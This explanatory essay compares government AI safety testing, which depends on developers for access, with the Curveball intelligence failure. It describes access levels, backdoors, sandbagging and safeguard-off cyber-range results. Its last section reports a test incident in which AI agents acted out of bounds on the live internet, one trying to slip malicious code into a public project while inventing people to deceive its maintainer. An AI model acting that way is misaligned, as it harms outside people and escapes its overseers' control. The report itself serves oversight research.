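# Government AI risk assessments that depend on access and disclosures granted by AI developers

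## How governments learn what advanced AI models can do

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In AI policy, they are called frontier developers. Since 2023, several governments have opened offices, known as AI safety institutes, to find out whether these models could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, or could act on their own in ways that people would struggle to stop. The institutes employ capable researchers and write their own tests. But until a new model is released, it is kept on computers the developer controls, so officials who want to test it or read what the developer has learned about it usually have to ask the developer.

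### From a training run to an official judgment

Take a single question, whether a new model can break into computers, and follow the answer from the developer's offices to a government report.

Partway through training, the developer's staff test the current version of the model on some hacking exercises. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the testers hide a string of text in a target machine and the model passes if it finds the string. The developer controls the whole test, including which version and exercises to use and whether to record the result. It also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through better prompts, software tools, additional training or extra computing. A low score after a month of elicitation is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low score after an afternoon, but the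 written result may not show how long the testers spent.

Developers usually publish a system card with the release, reporting their own tests, safeguards and risk judgments. They may include the hacking score in full, in summary or not at all. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic then had a duty to disclose safety problems to the public, although OpenAI issued a system card with each launch.

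By this time a third-party evaluator may have run hacking exercises too. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both government and the developer, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test models or review a developer's safety claims. (The British institute uses the term more loosely, to include itself.) The evaluator picks its own tasks and does its own analysis, but the developer picks the evaluator, the version of the model, the number of days and the background information. Sometimes that information is only an attestation, a formal statement that the evaluator relies on without checking. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

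A government institute works under much the same conditions as the company, but it can use highly sensitive information about hostile actors that the company lacks. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British AI Security Institute's account of its first year or so, explains that turning a test score into a risk assessment requires a model of how harm would occur: who would attack, by what route, and which missing skill the AI would supply. Building that model often takes this kind of information.

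Testing time is harder to get. The AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Manual testing by specialists takes another one to two weeks. Full expert attacks on the model, sometimes with trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. By the institute's figures, that is barely enough for the automated tests. Its staff try to compensate by designing and approving the experiments, and even drafting the report, before they receive the model.

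The last step is the published assessment, which the government writes. It must still leave out the developer's trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. In the United States, it has become uncertain whether assessments will be published at all. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a news-agency report of November 2026, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular systems no longer appeared. NIST, the centre's parent agency, does list new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents, so the halt may apply mainly to test results.

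### The institutes and their legal standing

The British government opened the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute, also abbreviated AISI, on 14 February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own, so it gets access to unreleased models by agreement with the companies.

Its American counterpart began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute remained. In June, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to serve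 as industry's main point of contact in the federal government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The third name appears on a NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the centre's role in almost the same words. The name probably changed because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", an order that ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* mentions in passing. Most of the centre's records, and most writing about it, use the name CAISI.

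AP puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reports that the head of NIST was standing in as its director. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

The AI Office, which the European Commission created within its own organisation in early 2024, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office has a statutory power to demand information from developers. Developers can also sign a Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper largely because the Code does not specify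 what "appropriate" means.

### How voluntary access began

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to Haven, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed there that they were responsible for the framework for AI in their own countries and that testing should cover potentially harmful capabilities. That year leading developers also promised the British government access to their models. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, quote one such promise of "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. The quoted wording does not specify, for example, how early access would begin, which version it would cover or how long it would last. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their promises, while Haven could not establish whether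 OpenAI had shared anything before launch.

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

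Neither the government nor the companies published the memoranda. Haven found no means of enforcement in the announcement, no consequence for a company that ignored a result, and no definition of what result would call for action. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a company that offered four days of access to a heavily safeguarded model had kept its word. Some of the difficulty was practical. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told Politico that April that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to carry out.

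The network has since grown. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The terms are not much more public than before. On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still unpublished some weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

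### What each level of access lets a tester establish

"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to a desk inside the company, and the conclusions a tester can draw vary accordingly.

A tester with black-box access sends the model ordinary queries and reads its answers. If the model breaks into a target machine during a test, the tester knows it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused or been given a poor prompt, or the tester may have stopped too soon. It is easy to underestimate how many attempts are needed. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. A patient attacker may make that many, but a tester using a commercial service with a usage limit may not be able to.

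Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A developer can give testers a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and can also switch off the filters. Testers can then see whether a model lacks an ability or was only refusing to use it. The AI Security Institute asks for versions with and without safeguards because comparing them also shows how much the safeguards contribute. Access to the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer, also helps testers distinguish refusal from inability.

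Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at various points in training. Testers can compare copies from before and after safety training to investigate whether the later model has lost an ability or merely stopped displaying it. Early copies also give testers more time. The AI Security Institute was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, though its staff said it was an open scientific question how similar the proxy would have to be to the model the public gets.

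Charnock and colleagues call partial access to a model's internals grey-box access. It can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. For a short, fixed answer, the tester can use them to calculate the chance of success directly and skip most of those 3,000 attempts. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is extra training on the tester's own examples. Fine-tuning tends to bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a more trustworthy upper limit on what the model can do.

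**Model weights.** Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Full access to them, called white-box access, lets a tester observe and alter the model's internal activity as it answers, and retrain it towards any goal. These methods can reveal problems that may not show in the model's behaviour, such as a backdoor (a concealed trigger for some unwanted behaviour) or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. To reduce the risk of theft, they suggest that evaluators work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

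A developer can disclose its internal testing through a yes-or-no statement, a description of its methods, or the complete reports and transcripts. Only the complete records would let an outsider see whether a poor score came from a weak model or a weak test. They would also show whether the developer had reported results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets around them. The AI Security Institute also wants regular technical discussions with the employees who know the model best, partly to learn which elicitation techniques work. Documents do not replace access to the model, because a backdoor can be very hard to find through queries even for a tester who has the whole training dataset.

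Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels and match each level to one of the standards the European Code uses to define "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, developer's assertions about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
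| AL2, "state of the art" | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, filter responses | Adds detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Adds full access to internals and retraining towards any goal | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

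The matching is the researchers' own interpretation of the Code and relies on public information, so some evaluators may have had more access than the paper records. Even so, the column on time reflects poorly on the companies. The paper's categories for time before release range from none, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days, though no company appears to have granted more than 20. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, well short of even the lowest level in the table. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Extra documents are also less useful to evaluators who have no time to read them.

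### The problem, and four views of it

An AI developer has the best evidence about its model and also the largest stake in what a government concludes about it. The developer knows what went into the training, what the early versions did and which tests its staff ran and then dropped. It could also lose sales or have to delay a launch if a government decides that the model is dangerous. Kolt and colleagues, three of whom worked at Google DeepMind, describe an information deficit between industry and government, so people who have worked in the industry have raised the problem too. This deficit can distort an assessment even if nobody lies. For ordinary business reasons, a developer can offer one week of testing where four would be better, or a summary where a transcript exists, and either choice makes a dangerous ability less likely to be discovered.

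There are four views on how much official risk assessments can rely on evidence from AI developers. One group would build on the existing voluntary agreements between governments and developers. A second would treat every company document as a statement by an interested party and discount it accordingly. A third wants to place independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to systems, records and staff. A fourth wants laws that require developers to hand over the evidence.

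## What Curveball taught about sources that someone else controls

Intelligence services have depended on access that others control for much longer than AI safety institutes have. Many of their reports come from people they cannot meet, because a foreign partner, known as a liaison service, found those people first and keeps control of them. One of the best-documented failures of liaison reporting involved an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. American agencies relied on him heavily in the months before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. After the invasion, investigators found no such factories.

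Most of what the public knows about the affair comes from *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), by the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction. President George W. Bush had asked the Commission to explain why the agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons, and its members and staff interviewed hundreds of officials and read thousands of pages of internal documents. The chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, refers to the service that held Curveball only as a foreign liaison service. Journalists have identified it as the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service.

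### From one man's story to "high confidence"

The agencies had previously underestimated Iraq's germ weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to about 30,000. After UN inspectors left in 1998, the CIA had no informants of its own reporting on Iraq's weapons programmes. As of 2001 it had only a handful of Iraqi informants on any subject.

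Curveball, a chemical engineer, had sought asylum in Germany. The BND questioned him there and sent the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collects information from human sources for the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him. He described several mobile production units and said one had begun making biological agent as early as 1997. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident at one of the units killed twelve workers.

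Official descriptions of Iraq's programme became steadily more certain after that.

| Date | Statement | What it conveyed about biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special report by the intelligence agencies | A single credible source "suggests" that Iraq has made them, but the agencies cannot confirm it |
| October 2001 | Paper by WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
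| September 2002 | Testimony to Senate committees by George Tenet, who headed the CIA | "We know" that Iraq can make them in mobile units |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgment | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |

The Commission traced this shift largely to Curveball's information. But the DIA had circulated the last of his reports by the end of September 2001, so the agencies made firmer statements in 2002 mostly because they had grown more confident in the information they already had. Three other people supplied one report each on mobile facilities, and all three accounts later proved unreliable or doubtful.

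His reports also influenced assessments of Iraq's chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little left of its chemical programme. Curveball's reports led them away from that view, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council.

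### How the story came apart

That summer American analysts went to Iraq to examine two captured trailers. Curveball had picked out parts from photographs of the trailers that he said resembled those on the units he had described. Investigators concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The supposed designers of the mobile factories denied knowing anything about the project, and none of them knew who Curveball was. He had said the secret programme began in 1995 at the government office where he worked, but his supervisors there reported that he had lost his job that year. Relatives said he had spent long periods abroad, and in January 2004 the CIA obtained travel records confirming that he was out of Iraq when the fatal accident supposedly happened.

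The BND finally let CIA officers question Curveball in March 2004. They asked about a site where he said the trailers had driven in and out. Satellite pictures showed a six-foot wall across the route, and he could not or would not explain it. The CIA formally withdrew his reports that May. Its officers suspected that he had lied to win permanent asylum. In 2011 Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, told the *Guardian* that he had instead lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

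The travel records had already convinced most of the analysts by January, before the interview removed the remaining doubt. The most damaging evidence came from people and documents that neither Curveball nor the BND controlled. Most of it was unavailable before the invasion, but two foreign services had pointed out the wall in 2001.

### Checking a report and checking a source

The DIA did not try to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officials told the Commission that they were only a "conduit" for his reports, and that a source was valid if analysts found the information credible. The Commission called this a major failure because it confused judging whether information is credible with checking whether the source is truthful.

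An analyst at a desk can check whether a report is consistent, whether the technology would work and whether someone in the source's position could have known such things. Curveball did well on these points. American contractors reproduced the design he had described and found that it worked, but this showed only that somebody could build such a factory. Other evidence confirmed that some buildings were where he had said they were, but a former employee could describe the buildings correctly and still invent what went on inside.

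Source validation is a different job, and it falls to the collectors. They try to establish whether the source had the access he claims, what he wants, whether his earlier reports held up and whether a hostile service is directing him. This is harder when a liaison service keeps the source to itself, but the CIA routinely attempts it anyway. One CIA officer who worked on relations with the BND learned something about Curveball's motives without meeting him. She noticed that his reporting had improved markedly over time and then fallen off once he had secured the German equivalent of a green card.

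When the CIA raised the lack of vetting with the DIA in February 2003, the official who received the message said he was "shocked" that anyone might think Curveball unreliable. A colleague replied, in a message accidentally sent to the CIA, that the CIA was up to its old tricks.

### The service that would not share him

The BND told the Americans that Curveball would refuse to talk to them, and said several times that he spoke no English. One American, a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA, did meet him in May 2000 for a medical evaluation. Evidence that Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent, or vaccinated against one, would have supported his story about the accident. The results were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a bad hangover. His English meant that the BND had given a false reason for refusing access,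 but the CIA does not appear to have drawn any conclusion from this.

The Americans made no serious effort to reach Curveball until the autumn of 2002, around the time the National Intelligence Estimate went to press. The CIA asked again for access on 18 December because the US government wanted to use his claims in public. Two days later the BND refused access but agreed to public use, provided that the Americans protected the source. On 24 January the CIA asked for transcripts of the questions and answers within three days. At the deadline, its station in Germany was still trying to get them. By then, American agencies had relied on the BND's account of the interviews for three years.

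The Commission thought the CIA's leaders should have pushed harder for access to Curveball, even if that seriously damaged their relationship with the BND. That seems right given what was at stake, though nobody can know whether the BND would have agreed. When it did grant access, a year into the war, Curveball's story had largely been discredited, so the BND had much less to protect.

### Warnings that stayed out of the text

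The CIA did receive warnings about Curveball. In early 2001 the BND described him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service that was getting his reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The service continued to support him officially.

The bluntest warning came at a lunch in late September or early October 2002, when the head of the CIA division that dealt with the BND asked a BND representative for a meeting with Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative answered that it would be a waste of time because Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might well be a fabricator. He added that the BND would publicly deny this to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed the remarks to three offices but did not think them especially important,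 because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

On 19 December one of his senior officers argued with a WINPAC analyst about Curveball. The officer objected that the CIA had not vetted Curveball and knew very little about him. The analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting and regarded the analyst as the master of the case. The assistant's written summary began with the agencies' judgment that Curveball was credible and the reasons for it. The possibility that the BND was downgrading its own opinion of him appeared only later, in the questions and answers.

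More explicit messages followed. On 27 January the station in Germany reported that the BND had been unable to verify Curveball's information, and urged serious thought before anyone used it on such an important subject. McLaughlin's assistant was sent an email stating that the BND could not vouch for the information. Meanwhile, Powell was spending long sessions at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. The Commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders told him about any of these doubts.

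The agencies had already dropped the most useful caveats from the October estimate. They attributed the claims about mobile factories to multiple sources, although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each. They also called him a "credible" defector. They apparently meant that his descriptions were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take the word to mean that he was trustworthy. They did not mention that American intelligence had never gained direct access to him or that the BND found him hard to handle.

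Part of the trouble was that the operations officers who distrusted Curveball did not realise how much of the estimate rested on him. The analysts knew, but they trusted him. A single sentence recording both the doubts about him and the estimate's reliance on him would probably have been enough to alarm a senior reader, but nobody had the job of writing it.

### Why the analysts believed him

The analysts working on Iraqi germ weapons had seen much of the unfavourable material about Curveball, including messages about his behaviour shared by the CIA's operations side, and they still found him convincing. The additional information did not help them much, because they explained it away.

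Iraq had deceived the agencies before 1991, and they were determined not to be fooled again. When satellite pictures showed a wall where Curveball's trailers were supposed to pass, analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to mislead them. When satellite pictures didn't show the mobile units another source had described, analysts inferred that Iraq was hiding them. A CIA memorandum treated years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the units were well hidden. An analyst who reasons this way can count both a discovery and a failed search as confirmation, so no observation could count against the theory.

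The Commission blamed these assumptions more than the managers who failed to pass on the warnings. It also doubted that the agencies should have drawn such a broad conclusion from one source they had never reached, even if nothing had cast suspicion on him. Reforms that only increase disclosure may therefore not be enough. Better access to Curveball would have given the analysts better evidence, but they would still have had to be willing to change their minds.

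### What the participants dispute

McLaughlin denied that anyone gave him a clear warning. The division chief told the Commission that he went to McLaughlin shortly before Powell's speech and said that Curveball could be a fabricator. He said McLaughlin seemed to be hearing of the problem for the first time. McLaughlin had no memory of such a meeting, and his calendar did not show one. He remembered strong assurances from the WINPAC analyst and insisted he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known of serious doubts.

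Each account has some support. Two colleagues who had not been in the room recalled the division chief telling them about the conversation, one of them soon after it took place. Another officer remembered summarising the division chief's concerns in an email meant for McLaughlin. McLaughlin pointed out that if a BND representative really had called Curveball a possible fabricator, the CIA should have issued a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of his reports, but it did not. He also said that no one came to him after the speech to say that the material was unreliable. Tenet likewise denied the division chief's claim to have mentioned problems with the German reporting in a telephone call the night before the speech.

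The Commission was confident that doubts about Curveball reached McLaughlin in some form, but less sure that he heard them in full. It noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. If that happened here, the division chief could have believed he had given a warning while McLaughlin heard only a passing worry.

Five officials from Germany's BND gave their own version to Bob Drogin and John Goetz for *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, a 2005 *Los Angeles Times* investigation. They maintained that they had told the Americans they could not verify Curveball's claims. By their account, he had never claimed to have made germ weapons himself or to have seen anyone else do so, and American leaders exaggerated his claims.

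The CIA's messages from January 2003 support the BND on verification, but the BND's official conduct was much less cautious. At a conference in 2001, the BND and other services, including American ones, judged the core of the reporting reliable. In December 2002 the BND approved public use of the material, which McLaughlin took as a sign of confidence. The BND was in effect giving a favourable opinion of Curveball officially and a doubtful one in private, and the Americans could choose the one that suited them.

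### Why services accept these terms

Intelligence agencies use liaison reports because they often have no other way to reach a target. The United States had no embassy in Baghdad and hardly any informants in Iraq, while the BND had an Iraqi engineer who was willing to talk. The intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims described liaison in *Foreign Intelligence Liaison* (2006) as collection that one service subcontracts to another through barter. The collecting service may get other intelligence, money, training or political support in return.

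Viewing the arrangement as a trade explains much of the BND's behaviour. A subcontractor that introduces its customer to its supplier may soon have nothing to sell, so it keeps the source to itself and passes on reports that it has selected and written up. It also sets conditions on how the customer may use the reports. The BND agreed to public use of Curveball's claims but did not want them attributed to Germany, which made it harder for outsiders to ask what the Germans thought of him.

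Intelligence services keep secrets to protect people as well as out of commercial instinct. CIA officers feared that Iraq would kill Curveball's family if his identity came out. In two other cases before the war, foreign services withheld a source's identity from the Americans because they feared leaks. A recipient usually cannot tell a real need to protect someone from a wish to avoid awkward questions, since the partner would give the same answer either way.

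If the recipient presses too hard or publicly questions a partner's source, the partner may also share less in future, perhaps on an unrelated subject such as terrorism. Each decision to hold back is sensible on its own, but together they can leave the recipient depending on a source it has never tested.

James Walsh examined this bargain in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010). He argued that each side has reason to fear that the other will break the deal. The sender may withhold or distort information, and the recipient may pass secrets on. Governments that trust each other can accept this risk. When trust is weak, Walsh found, a powerful state can sometimes gain the right to oversee its partner's intelligence work directly, in return for benefits the partner wants. The proposals to put evaluators inside AI companies and to compel disclosure by law are similar remedies.

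The Commission still called for more and better reporting from liaison partners, and it considered the criticism of American reliance on them somewhat overstated. It accepted that agencies would sometimes have to use sources they had not fully vetted, but it wanted readers of an assessment to know how far the agencies trusted each source.

### The British version of the same error

In 2004 a committee under Lord Butler reviewed British intelligence on Iraq's weapons and found a related problem, which better detection of lies would not have fixed. The later Iraq Inquiry quotes a passage from the Butler Review about a source who reported on mobile biological factories and whom the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) could not meet. The passage does not name him, but the subject and the dates fit Curveball.

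Butler's committee found that the reports that reached London misstated what the source had said. Reported correctly, his information would have been inconsistent with the judgment that Iraq held stocks of recently made biological agent. The committee concluded that if SIS had been able to speak to him from 2000 onwards, the main evidence for that judgment would not have existed. The error mattered a great deal because the official British assessments of biological weapons production all relied on intelligence about mobile facilities.

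This fits the BND officials' complaint that others had exaggerated Curveball's claims. So the reporting had two separate faults. Curveball made things up, and somebody along the way turned his inventions into a stronger claim. The second could have happened even if he had been honest. The committee still thought it reasonable for British assessments to mention reports that Iraq was seeking mobile facilities, but it objected to concluding from those reports that Iraq had fresh stocks.

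British intelligence reports also contained hearsay from other sources. According to a press account carried by Global Policy Forum, one of MI6's main sources spoke with authority on some subjects but on others repeated what he had heard in his own circle. Butler's committee also found weaknesses in MI6's quality control section, which had suffered from the budget cuts of the 1990s just as demand for reports on Iraq was rising. As a result, some reports were given more weight than they deserved.

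### Four questions for evidence about AI

The Curveball case suggests four questions to ask about any evidence a government gets through someone else, including evidence AI developers supply.

The BND controlled access to Curveball, but it had not created him and had no product whose sales depended on his story. An AI developer makes the model, sells it, and decides who may test it, so it has both the defector's interest in being believed and the liaison service's control over access.

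Curveball had reasons to make Iraq look dangerous. A developer waiting to launch a product usually has reasons to make it look safe, but may also want customers and investors to think the product is very capable. The developer's bias can therefore differ from one claim to the next, and officials cannot correct for it by adjusting every claim in the same way.

AI safety institutes have more direct access to models than the CIA had to Curveball, since they can often test a model themselves, if only for a few days. They also need to question the developer's staff and see the original test records, just as the CIA needed the interview transcripts as well as access to Curveball.

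An assessment's caveats can be lost before the final text. Suppose an institute spends four days testing a model with its safeguards switched on and fails to get it to break into a computer. A summary might report that the institute found no dangerous hacking ability, and a minister's briefing might then state that the model has none. Each version is only a little shorter than the last, but the briefing no longer mentions that the test lasted four days or that the safeguards were on.

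## The case for voluntary partnership

Supporters of voluntary agreements think asking developers for access has worked well. Companies have given officials access to unreleased models, turned off safeguards for them and helped them investigate what the models did. A law might eventually secure the same cooperation, but supporters argue that none has done so yet, and new models arrive every few months.

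The companies make this case too. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "closely engaging with the safety institutes" would become more important as models grew more capable, according to CBS News. A company that prefers voluntary testing to regulation has a reason to praise it, so the test results are better evidence for voluntary partnership than company statements are.

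### What the companies hand over

CAISI, the American testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release and carry out targeted research on them. The developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Some of the testing is classified.

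Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said the agreements would "help us scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment". By its own count, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, which is a lot for a small office. The total doesn't show how thorough they were, because a few days of automated tests and a month of attacks by specialists could each count as one evaluation.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI therefore had arrangements with five leading developers without a new law from Congress. But if officials can rewrite agreements this easily, a later administration or a company can also weaken them.

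Britain's AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI. AISI has also tested an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and attacked the monitoring systems that companies use internally to catch misbehaving models, neither of which an outsider could do with an ordinary customer account.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

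AISI's tests of hacking ability are the clearest public example of what this access produces. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, each testing a skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in websites. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent.

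The other tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A model has to carry out a whole attack on its own, so one weak skill can ruin the attempt. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's defences. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find. The model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to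 Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The prediction failed on 1 December, when AISI published AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None |
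| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 11 of 11, plus one run that an infrastructure fault cut short |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was better at The Last Ones. The Zero Energy results are much more decisive. GPT-6.2 Astra completed twelve runs in a row, which a model with a 75 per cent success rate would do only about 3 per cent of the time, so its success rate under the test conditions was probably higher than 75 per cent. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

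AISI listed many reasons to interpret this result cautiously. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. In other ways, the test may have understated the models' abilities. AISI thought better software tools, a larger budget or a human guide could each improve the results.

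The tests informed official advice on the day AISI published the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, urged organisations to reassess their defences, and the agency advised them to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. In this case at least, the public received the caveats along with the result. Haigh warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

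The public warning still came about two weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* includes this reply and adds that the Prime Minister saw the findings before the public did.

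### Results that embarrassed the developers

Depending on AI companies for access did not stop AISI from publishing unfavorable findings about their models in 2026. Two of its reports described those models deceiving people or attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack.

In July, AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge, in 122 runs across two ranges. It had asked the developers to turn off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, and it left the models connected to the internet so they could download tools. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine in an unusual way. They stopped the runs within about an hour and then reviewed all 122.

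AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. In the worst case, an agent (a model working through a task by itself with software tools) tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

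The test shows that the behaviour is possible, but it is a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, but most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

AISI also admitted mistakes. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable without going out of bounds. The agents had no instructions about how they could use the internet, and AISI had no monitoring designed to catch out-of-bounds behaviour as it happened. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters. His point is fair, but some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

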